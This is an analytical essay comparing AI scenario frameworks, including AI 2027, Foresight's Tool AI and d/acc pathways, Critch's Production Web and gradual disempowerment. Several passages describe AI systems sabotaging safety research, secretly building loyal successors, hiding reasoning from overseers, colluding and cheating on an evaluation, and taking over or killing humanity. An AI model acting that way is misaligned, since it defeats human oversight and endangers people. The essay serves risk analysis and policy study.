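| Takeover by an AI system | Loss of control; clear | No place; the AI in Deus Ex Machina leaves |
| Power grab by a few people | Silicon blackmail; poor, since governments survive | Ouroboros or Big Brother Is Watching; fair |
| Lasting competition among AI-equipped powers | Multipolar world; clear | Wild West; fair |
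| Gradual loss of human influence | The cognitive revolution; clear | No good place |
| War or collapse | Hot war; clear for war only | Ouroboros or Living with the Land; clear for collapse, but the set excludes extinction |

The Centre's set describes gradual disempowerment better than any framework so far. In its scenario "The cognitive revolution", people approve whatever AI systems recommend, withdraw from politics and grow richer, and no single event takes control from them. The set's most surprising omission is a fast takeoff that leaves one human-led power dominant. Its rapid takeoff scenario has two winners, one American and one Chinese.

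The test world has many firms and great numbers of AI agents. Like the Centre's Multipolar world, it has three blocs, limits on AI and no dominant power. But its economy is closer to The agent economy, because it grows fast and agents run its businesses, whereas in Multipolar world the limits freeze commercial AI and markets crash. If the test world's treaty covers enough countries, it also counts as a multilateral safety agreement, which would put the test world nearer to Licensed utopia. Replacing the blocs with one world government would rule out the Multipolar world ending, but of the nine parameters, only those that assume separate governments would need to change.

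In the technosphere study's terms, the test world is ruled by a few. It fits the Wild West scenario if people still direct the AI agents. If the agents are fully autonomous, it fits no scenario, because the researchers combined fully autonomous technology only with distributed power. Under a single world government, the test world would count as rule by one, or as rule by all if the government were a democracy in which everyone had a real say. In the study's scenarios, scarcity persists under rule by one and has ended under rule by all.

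## AI 2027 and the Foresight Institute's decentralised pathway

Some writers on AI produce one or two long stories, with dates, figures and invented organisations, instead of a set of short scenarios. The best-known example, AI 2027, starts with several competing companies and ends with power highly concentrated. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, commissioned similar stories because it thought futures with more limited AI or more dispersed power rarely got such detailed treatment.

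### How the authors wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI could surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, supplied the content with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the highly ranked forecaster Eli Lifland. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

The AI 2027 team wrote about the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again several times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a developing crisis, and collected comments from more than 100 people. They weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the first one they reached was human extinction. They then wrote a more hopeful ending that branches off in October 2027, which was harder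 because the situation was already bad by then. They do not recommend the course taken in either ending.

Unlike most scenario planners, the AI 2027 team wanted to predict accurately. But 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, not the year by which they thought it had an even chance of arriving. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 55% later or never, then 2027 is the most likely single year, even though the forecaster thinks AGI will probably not arrive before 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but he thought specific hypotheses were worth stating even if each was unlikely.

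### From several companies to one project

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads its American rivals by three to nine months in late 2025. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and AI 2027 tracks the effect with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. By then, 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 are doing the research, and each is better at it than any human.

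In AI 2027, China merges its best researchers into a single project, DeepCent, and steals an earlier OpenBrain model in February 2027. This keeps China in the race, but it has only about 10% of the world's computing power for AI. OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%.

In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, whose multiplier is 25. At that rate, OpenBrain makes about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months. A two-month lead would have mattered little in 2025, when the multiplier was close to 1. The scenario thus gives a numerical example of Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff can turn a small lead into world domination.

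Secrecy also helps OpenBrain. It keeps its best models for its own research, and at first only a few dozen American officials know what these models can do. Trailing companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but by then it has the President's support.

In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while China is only two months behind.

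### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4 instead of obeying the company. Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials come to depend on it. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart then each persuade their own country's armed forces to build robot weapons. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty, under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AI systems, though people believe it will serve both nations, and in the words of *AI 2027*, it "has no rival". In 2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

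In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two members' votes decide whether humanity survives. Researchers cut the shared memory that links copies of Agent-4. The isolated copies can't keep their lies consistent, and the researchers collect enough evidence to shut the system down. They replace it with a less capable model that reasons in readable English.

The delay narrows OpenBrain's lead. To protect what remains, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

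By mid-2028 OpenBrain has an obedient superintelligence, Safer-4, while China has DeepCent-2, which only pretends to be obedient. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. The two systems divide the resources of space between them and agree to build Consensus-1 to enforce the bargain. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about a decoy peace treaty. In 2029 poverty is disappearing, but a very small group of people controls the AI systems.

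The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Its members could take over the country, and some fantasise about it. They hold back partly because they fear that their allies or their AI systems would betray them. Each member can also read the others' conversations with the AI, and only the full committee can approve changes to the AI's goals. The committee votes to keep the 2028 election fair, partly because someone might expose any rigging. In this ending, the most important remaining checks on power are therefore the ones that these 10 to 20 committee members place on each other.

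AI 2027's two endings differ in whether AI obeys its owners. They branch only after OpenBrain has pulled ahead and DeepCent has become its only serious foreign rival, so neither shows what would happen if several companies had stayed about equally advanced.

### Which steps the authors argue for

| Step that concentrates power | Support for it | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| One American company is months ahead of the rest | None; the fictional company avoids singling out a real one | Assumed |
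| AI takes over AI research | Trends in the tasks AI can complete, and separate forecasts for each stage | Argued, though the pace in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster |
| Only China can compete with the United States | Estimates of chip supplies and a detailed account of the theft | Argued |
| The government merges the American projects | The companies' leaders accept it in return for a share in control | Mostly assumed |
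| Copies of an AI pursue goals of their own as a group | An account of how training distorts the goals | Argued, but the authors say there is no consensus |
| The American and Chinese AI systems settle instead of fighting | A method for enforcing the deal | The method is argued, the motive mostly assumed |

AI 2027 defends the merger of the American projects much more briefly than the technical steps. In their notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President to stop OpenBrain. They concede that taking data centres from unwilling companies would be a political and legal nightmare, and suggest that the companies' leaders could be bought off. But a single large company that refused could delay the transfer in court for months, and OpenBrain can't wait that long because DeepCent is already catching up.

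The settlement between the AI systems doesn't rely on trust, because both countries replace their chips in stages with chips that can run only the new AI. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of its chips have been replaced, it has to fight that 30% as well as its rival. This explains how a merger could hold, but not why the systems would choose one over a stable balance, which would also avoid a war.

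A merger also requires each system to be able to build a successor with exactly the goals they have agreed on. AI 2027 calls this impossible today but expects it to be easy once someone works out how to control superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations' Loss of control ending also has rival AI systems building a joint successor, but it came out three months after AI 2027, so it may not be independent support.

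### What the gradings measure

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the story (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace from its publication in April 2025, the AI that outperforms the best human programmers would arrive in March 2028 instead of March 2027, and full superintelligence in about May 2029 instead of December 2027. This is only a rough guide, since the story's later progress depends on AI speeding up research, which is much harder to measure than a test score.

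The AI Futures Project has said that the grading may be too harsh. When the team wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025, because a study that found AI slowing programmers down had not yet appeared. They now think the benefit in late 2025 was about what they had originally estimated for the start of that year. Part of the measured delay would then come from that overestimate.

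Their newest assessment, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), is a forecast rather than another grading. It reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. One of its milestones is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it.

All these figures concern the speed of AI progress, which doesn't determine whether one company ends up in charge or many stay roughly equal. The evidence on who holds power is mixed. AI 2027 puts China about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, close to the average gap that Epoch AI measured. But the lead among released models changes often, which suggests a closer race between companies than AI 2027 describes. A company could still have a longer lead in models it has not released, as OpenBrain does in the scenario's 2027.

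### Tool AI and d/acc

The Foresight Institute published AI Pathways in August 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts, drafted its two scenarios, and revised them in response to the experts' comments. In Tool AI, people build very capable systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own. In d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, people speed up technologies that protect them and help them cooperate without a central authority.

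The institute presents both futures as plausible under certain conditions, not as predictions. To make the scenarios easier to test, it worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about their milestones, with a $5,000 prize for the best comments.

Tool AI aims to deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI without its risks. Public funds would also own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories and pay dividends to citizens, giving them some income even if their work lost its value. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. Erkers later explained that they mostly saw it as an interim solution that would leave time to prepare for AGI. In a commenter's survey of an online forum, only one of 39 votes favoured banning AI agents, although the question implied a permanent ban.

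AI companies were already selling agents widely by 2026, so governments would now have to restrict an existing business. A country that refused could gain an advantage over the rest. Tool AI therefore needs some form of common enforcement, and control of that enforcement would largely determine who holds power.

The d/acc future relies on local alternatives to large central systems:

- Energy. Communities own solar panels and batteries. In normal times they earn money by selling services to the main grid, and in a blackout they disconnect and run on their own.
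- Food. Local farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture.
- Science. Researchers divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, so they depend less on any one institution.

The projects that do best in this future are useful to the central system. Their backup equipment earns enough in ordinary use to cover its cost, so communities do not have to pay for equipment that stands idle. A town that can supply its own power is also harder to coerce by cutting off its electricity.

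Petrini and Erkers admit that the benefits would be uneven. Rich communities could afford several days of backup, while poorer regions would remain vulnerable. A commenter on the announcement doubted that most places could manage even several days, because enough batteries would be too expensive at present. He also said container farms would be inefficient if they relied on artificial light. If he is right, local systems could help a town through a short emergency but would give it little protection against a government prepared to wait.

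A bigger difficulty is that these measures disperse energy and food, whereas in AI 2027 chips and automated research concentrate power. A town with its own solar panels would still depend on distant companies for its AI. Other proposals for decentralised AI address this more directly. For example, an organisation could encrypt a model and send it to hospitals or firms, which would train it on their own data without being able to copy the model. The organisation would never see the data, so nobody would need to collect it all in one place. This is not yet practical for large AI systems. Under another proposal, personal AI agents would find partners, negotiate contracts and check that others keep their promises, so people could make large agreements without a central broker.

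The Foresight Institute consulted 13 people on each future. The d/acc group included Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who introduced the idea, and two of the institute's own staff. The institute also funds decentralised technology. Advocates are well placed to explain how such a world should work, but they are less likely to look hard for ways it could fail.

### Whether defence can keep up

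Defences have to improve as more people gain access to dangerous technology. Suppose 1,000 groups could each launch a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year. On average, there would be ten attempts a year, and if defences stopped 99% of them, one would succeed about every ten years. With 10,000 such groups, about one would succeed every year. To return to one a decade, defences would have to stop 99.9% of attempts. A dispersed world therefore becomes RAND's Wild Frontier unless defences improve as fast as access spreads or attacks do only limited damage.

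Defences must also reach everybody in time. Cheap tools for finding software flaws help only if people install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. Uneven protection endangers rich communities too, because an engineered disease that spreads in an undefended region can reach them later.

The balance between attack and defence also depends on how equal the two sides are. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper, which they take to predict that cyber defence will eventually have the advantage as AI improves. In their slowdown ending, the United States and China reach a deadlock in cyberspace in December 2027, when their AI systems are about equally capable. Even then, American attacks slow DeepCent by about 25%. Two months later, OpenBrain is ahead again and the attacks slow DeepCent by 40%. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate a problem for d/acc. Technology that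 protects people well against their equals may not protect them against an opponent with far better AI, so d/acc also needs some way to stop any one power from getting too far ahead.

### The case for writing multipolar stories

Supporters of decentralised AI have invited others to write more multipolar scenarios. They argue that stories with short timelines mostly lean towards one dominant power. In the hopeful versions, AI companies work closely with a government or come under its control. In the bad ones, an AI escapes and takes over. The supporters claim only that writers have neglected multipolar worlds, not that such worlds are certainly safer or more likely.

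They see dangers in having either one AI project or many. A single project could become the kind of bad singleton Bostrom describes, which nobody outside can correct. With many projects, competition can force each to act against the common interest, and a small group might gain the means to kill everyone.

Having several AI systems can also both help and harm safety. Imagine five systems, each with an independent 70% chance of having the goals its developers intended. The chance that at least one has the right goals is 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵), but the chance that at least one has the wrong goals is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). More systems are therefore an advantage only if the good ones can restrain the bad. Independence is also a generous assumption, because companies that use similar training methods will tend to make the same mistakes.

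Supporters hope that AI systems with unrelated designs would be less likely to conspire, so people could use one to check another. They also hope that if two superintelligences came into conflict, people too weak to defeat either might still decide which one won. AI 2027 challenges both hopes, because its American and Chinese systems come from rival projects with different goals and still make a deal. That deal prevents the conflict in which human support might have mattered. But AI 2027 is one scenario, and a team with different assumptions could have written one in which the weaker system warns the humans instead.

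The claim that short timelines favour one dominant power holds for some of the works discussed so far. Both endings of AI 2027 fit it well, although the bad ending has a merger instead of an escape. *Situational Awareness* also fits, since Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. The Take-off scenario from the Centre for Future Generations fits too, because both its endings move towards a single authority.

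The Centre's other eight endings do not fit. All of them are multipolar by Bostrom's definition, including one with three blocs after a crisis in 2028. Most of RAND's eight futures are multipolar too, though RAND gives them no dates. A short timeline alone therefore doesn't lead to a single power. The stories that end with one mostly have AI improving so fast that rivals can't keep up, or AI systems that prefer to merge. This is a comparison of only a few works, and nobody chose them at random, but it suggests that a useful multipolar story would have to include a fast takeoff and explain why the balance survives it. The AI Futures Project has taken up part of this subject since AI 2027, in a post by Steven Veld from January 2026 called *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

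### What a single story can show

Critics can refute a vivid story by attacking one step. A reader of AI 2027 might object that the courts would stop the President, or that somebody would switch Agent-4 off. Critics can refute hopeful stories just as easily, and people on each side can think they have won the argument. The proportion of all possible futures that go well matters more, and one story hardly helps to estimate it.

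If 60 of 100 equally likely futures end badly and a critic proves that one of the bad ones is impossible, 59 of the remaining 99 still end badly, so the risk falls only from 60% to 59.6%. A refutation matters much more if it rules out a step that many of the bad futures share. For example, proof that AI can't speed up its own development would rule out every scenario that depends on AI doing so.

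The best reply to this objection is that writers discover such shared steps by filling in the details. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their exercises forced them to be far more concrete than people usually are when discussing AI. For example, Agent-4 can plot unnoticed partly because it reasons in a form that people can't read. They say the story would be importantly different and more optimistic if AI systems still reasoned mostly in honest English at that stage. A short scenario called "AI takeover" would probably not have revealed how much the outcome depends on honest, readable reasoning, which gives companies something definite to preserve.

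Detailed scenarios are less useful for exposing assumptions that their writers never vary. Kokotajlo and colleagues explored many other branches while writing AI 2027, but both published endings have one dominant American company. Comparing them teaches a reader a lot about how to control AI and much less about whether one company was bound to pull ahead. Scenarios by people who disagree about that would help more than a third ending by the same team. The team seems to agree, since it offered prizes for alternative scenarios.

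### The test world in both stories

In AI 2027, the closest equivalent to the test world, with its three blocs and AI treaty, is the December 2027 deadlock between the United States and China, which lasts only a few weeks.

To get from there to the test world, American companies would have to keep their own computing power, and a third bloc would have to catch up. Some European leaders in the story call for an independent project, but Europe's AI is too weak. Computing power alone wouldn't rule out a third bloc, since the story's figures leave about 20% of the world total outside China and American companies, twice DeepCent's share. But the many owners of that computing power would have to combine it.

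The AI systems would also have to keep serving their separate owners, so the test world's treaty matters more here than in the other frameworks. The three blocs can remain independent if human inspectors enforce it. But if it is enforced by a jointly designed AI that no bloc can switch off, the treaty could end the multipolar world while all three governments appear to stay in place.

The test world doesn't fit Tool AI, because its agents run businesses and negotiate on their own. It is closer to d/acc, since private people have agents too and no single power dominates. But the three blocs hold most of the military power, and several firms own much of the computing infrastructure. Whether it counts as d/acc depends on whether a city could keep its essential services running if its bloc or main supplier cut it off, which the description doesn't specify.

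## Multipolar failure and gradual disempowerment

In AI 2027, people lose control because one AI system or a small committee gains it. People could also lose control in a world where many firms, states and AI systems compete and none wins. Writers on AI safety describe two ways this could happen. In a multipolar failure, competition between actors with advanced AI ends in catastrophe, although no single actor causes it. In gradual disempowerment, institutions stop depending on people and then slowly stop serving them. The two overlap because competition drives both.

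### Firms that trade mainly with one another

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story he calls the Production Web. The basic version has six steps:

1. Competing software firms sell management assistants that read a company's cash flows and messages and recommend decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly.
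2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly every industry automates its management, sometimes including the chief executive.
3. The most automated companies in materials, construction and utilities make deals with one another faster than people can. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can soon operate without any input from companies outside the group.
4. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
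5. Human-run banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show harm to consumers, which is what antitrust law looks for.
6. People eventually agree that the companies are working against human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended and supply basic needs, so nobody can stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people die out.

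In another version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries regulate loosely to attract the companies. Their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. A much faster version begins with automated trading organisations. Three of them start covering the planet with factories and, to avoid a conflict, divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Humanity does not survive, even though the three powers remain in balance.

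Critch calls what these versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member. Similarly, shutting down one company in the Production Web might achieve little, because another would take over its role. Critch does not think all such processes are harmful. For example, competition between providers of regulation might help rules keep up with technology.

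He gives war as another example. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens all-out retaliation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. The result is the same whether a machine retaliates automatically or officers follow standing orders. More reliable detectors would reduce the danger, but the two countries would still be threatening each other with annihilation.

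### Why obedient AI may not prevent it

Much AI safety research aims to align each system with what its owner or developer wants. That may not be enough. Suppose 100 firms each have a perfectly obedient AI manager. If a firm stops having people review the AI's decisions, it can act faster, and its owners gain 5. But the economy becomes harder for anyone to control, and the owners of all 100 firms lose 0.1 each. A firm's owners therefore gain a net 4.9 by ending review, whatever the other firms do. If all 100 firms end it, each firm's owners gain 5 and lose 10. An honest AI manager would explain all this and still advise its firm to end review. Only an agreement or a law that binds all the firms would help.

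Readers objected that the Production Web does not show this clearly. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters left over from training, which suggests that the AI managers were never fully aligned. A company that really served its owners would not let them run out of oxygen, and would put as much effort into food and air as into factories.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small errors accumulate. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, only about 37% would remain at the end. Errors multiply like this only if nobody corrects them, but Critch expects company boards to give up the chance to do so. He expects directors to cancel regular meetings with the AI manager because the meetings slow the company down, even after the AI warns them of the consequences.

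This pressure is stronger when looking after people takes more resources. Suppose one firm reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another of the same initial size diverts 2% of its investment to human needs and grows by 9.8%. After a century, the first firm is only about 20% larger. If human needs take 30% of investment, the second firm grows by 7% a year, and the first ends up almost 16 times as large. Critch accepts that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he thinks companies that ignore human values could win early, before anyone has agreed on limits.

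The early steps of the Production Web are fairly easy to believe because they require only ordinary competition and capable software. The last step is much harder to believe because it requires every owner, government and AI adviser to fail for years to stop the damage, even as it becomes obvious.

### How institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond companies. It says that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. The importance of this dependence is easy to miss because every modern society has had it.

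| Institution | Why it serves people now | What AI would change | Milder result | Severe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do most of the work and the spending | Firms use AI for the work, so less income reaches households | People may grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them | AI systems create, select and pass on ideas | Human culture flourishes at the margins | AI systems manipulate people in disputes they can't follow |
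| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | AI profits provide the taxes, and machines do the policing and administration | Elections continue but decide little | Governments manage people as a threat or an inconvenience |

For over a century, about 60% of output in the United States has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, both links between the economy and ordinary people would weaken unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale. The change might not look threatening at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before the last tasks are automated. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make the replacement happen sooner.

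The argument about culture comes from evolutionary theory. Ideologies that destroyed their followers tended to disappear with them, but an ideology that AI systems can spread by themselves doesn't need human followers to survive. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the milder outcome by comparing humanity's position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

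For the state, the closest precedent is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Its government can often buy the loyalty of important groups and ignore everyone else. Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway remained a democracy, but it was democratic before it found oil, and its government still needs citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government with automated forces would not need human soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

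Decline in one institution speeds up decline in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did, and the resulting laws and attitudes help them replace more workers. Remedies can also move the problem to another institution. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it may prevent poverty, but citizens then depend on the state for income when it no longer needs them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more control over what they read.

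None of this requires an AI system to seek power. Each company, ministry and household can have a good reason to use AI a little more, and the AI can do exactly what it is told. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also quote a later estimate by Critch, who sees an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. That figure is a personal judgement. Kulveit and colleagues explain how such a process could work but do not establish how likely it is.

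### One system or many

Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more concerned with AI systems that do seek power in ways nobody intended. He argues that such systems could cause a catastrophe by excluding humans from power, even if no single system ruled the world. No single person or institution rules the Earth today, yet chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them, and competition between human states has done little to change that.

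Carlsmith argues that the human position would be precarious if nearly all the most capable AI systems were seeking power in unintended ways and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition depends on a fast takeoff or on one developer being far ahead. Planners therefore have to consider whether humans would be among the powers in a given future, as well as how many powers there would be.

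Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar outcome that does not depend on Carlsmith's first condition. Better training could make AI systems less inclined to seek power, which might prevent the catastrophe Carlsmith describes, but it would not give governments a new reason to need their citizens.

### Why archetypes have trouble with these cases

Archetypes mostly describe end states, whereas the accounts above describe a path that can pass through several of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, involving many agents and no single defining event. A workshop group given a description of the world in 2040 would find no obvious moment when control passed from people to machines.

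Both accounts can look like Dator's continued growth for years, and in the milder form of gradual disempowerment crime even falls and public services improve. The severe form is even harder to classify because output keeps rising while people cannot afford necessities. An economist measuring production would call this growth, although the people living through it would call it collapse. Dator's categories work best when the economy and the people in it do well or badly together.

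Most scenario sets also don't record who has influence, although the harm in gradual disempowerment is that people lose it. Two worlds could have the same income, laws and number of states even if voters could still change government policy in only one of them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements that would distinguish the two, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. A scenario team could add these to each of its futures, whatever archetypes it uses. But delegation and loss of control look alike in such figures, since a company that lets AI make 90% of its decisions may or may not be able to resume making them itself.

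### Owners, voters and AI advisers

Critics of Hanson's emulation economy expect property to protect humans from poverty. Owners would also have the most direct means of stopping the drift toward disempowerment, but ownership doesn't guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because the aristocrats mostly stayed rich, the example is much better evidence that human owners could lose relative influence than that they could become destitute.

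Voters could demand limits on AI, and Carlsmith thinks societies might well correct their mistakes. For example, accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and human cloning is rare mainly for ethical reasons. His counterexample is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and the problem is still growing.

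Gradual disempowerment resembles climate change more than a reactor accident, because the harms arrive slowly and many people benefit in the meantime. It may be worse than climate change in one respect, because losing influence weakens people's ability to reverse the loss, whereas warming does not directly stop them from voting for climate policy.

AI advisers might help people notice in time. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates, which would faithfully represent a person's interests and keep up with negotiations too fast for humans. If everyone had an honest delegate, the directors in Critch's story would at least know what they were giving up. Delegates might also negotiate the agreement the 100 firms in the earlier example need. This seems the most promising reply to both accounts, since all the firms would be better off with a deal.

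If only some countries restrict AI to protect their citizens' influence, the countries that don't could end up with the strongest economies, while their people have the least say. The defensive technologies of d/acc offer limited help because nobody is attacking in the early stages of disempowerment.

### Public resistance and the social singularity

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that these accounts treat people as onlookers. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse and leave out feedback that would slow it. He proposes several mechanisms that could change its course:

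- Interpretation. People act on what they believe about a technology, and their beliefs can have real effects. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to.
- Mobilisation. People who lose work or autonomy may organise against AI, while those whose income depends on it organise in its defence.
- Lock-in. An early decision can fix a technology's course for a long time. Parliament settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges in 1846, and the Union victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others.
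- Divergence between regions. The European Union's worker protections may soften the loss of jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the use of AI and public debate about it.
- Attachment and resistance. Some people will form bonds with AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and try to win it back.

Jedlička calls the possible result a social singularity, a break in social life that is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and is powerful enough to redirect AI development. It could come before the technology exists and prevent the expected breakthrough altogether. A revolt could also fail, and a government that suppressed it might entrench the existing order for decades.

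His main historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He also notes that printing helped spread the ideas of the Reformation and probably contributed to the wars that followed. These cases support his claim that rapid technological change provokes conflict, but they are weaker evidence that conflict would stop disempowerment, since he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Present-day professionals may organise more effectively, and he cites the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, which won rules on the use of AI.

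But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the argument Jedlička is criticising is mainly about the loss of that need. If resistance has a 20% chance of succeeding in each decade, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five decades is about 67%. If the chance starts at 20% but halves every decade, as automation removes the need for workers and soldiers, the five-decade figure is only about 34%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main disagreement, which is over whether resistance will remain as effective as automation spreads. Jedlička has good reasons to expect resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues also have good reasons to think it will become less effective over time.

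Jedlička concludes that scenario writers should model AI futures as branching social pathways, with gradual disempowerment as one branch. His view is hard to test because it allows for a long decline before any uprising, so decades of calm would be consistent with it. He also admits that he has not turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios. A team could start by treating them as factors in a morphological analysis, for instance asking whether the public mobilises and whether regions regulate AI differently. It would then have to repeat these questions for each later period, since a failed protest in 2030 changes the chances of one in 2040.

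### Whether AI systems would check one another

People might keep control more easily if rival AI systems restrained each other. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that, in every outcome it considers, humanity would do better with several competing AI systems than with one dominant system, though people could still be miserable. Carlsmith adds that a power-seeking system would face defences that people had built with the help of better-behaved AI, as well as other systems with different goals, which might oppose it or cooperate with it.

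Multiple checks work well when they fail independently. If five AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous plans for unrelated reasons, all five will miss only one dangerous plan in 100,000. If they are copies with the same blind spot, all five will miss one in ten. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, warns in *Scaling Sameness* that shared failure is hard to detect because it looks like genuine agreement. An operator sees several systems approve a decision and concludes that it is safe.

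AI systems might also cooperate deliberately. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, reported that OpenAI agents in separate test environments had worked together for days to cheat on an evaluation (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The incident shows that keeping agents in separate environments does not guarantee that they act independently, but it shows little else. The agents came from one company and were taking the same test, so they had more reason to cooperate than agents working for rival firms or states would.

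AI systems may keep one another in check without protecting humans. In Critch's story, three factory-building organisations restrain one another well enough to avoid a war, but their truce does not help the people whose land they divide. A balance between AI systems helps humans only if at least some of the systems act on people's behalf and those people can tell whether they do.

### How the test world could fail

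The test world, with its three blocs, many firms and partial AI treaty, could become a Production Web if, for example, the treaty limited weapons but not the software that manages companies. Firms would move their operations to the bloc with the loosest rules, and the other two blocs would relax theirs to keep up. The firms' agents would come to trade mostly with one another. The failure would require only that every bloc relied on the firms for food and power and that none could shut them down without harming its own population. No firm would need to defeat or replace a bloc. A faster failure could also occur if the blocs relied on automated warning systems and one of those systems reported an attack that had not happened.

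Gradual disempowerment would require even fewer changes to the test world. Taxes on the firms' AI profits would replace taxes on wages, and each bloc would automate its army because the other two were doing so. AI agents already manage public services in the test world, so officials might approve decisions they no longer understood. Elections could continue throughout. The treaty would prevent this only if it also protected people's influence, for instance by requiring all three blocs to keep human soldiers and judges. Each bloc would be tempted to cheat on such a treaty.

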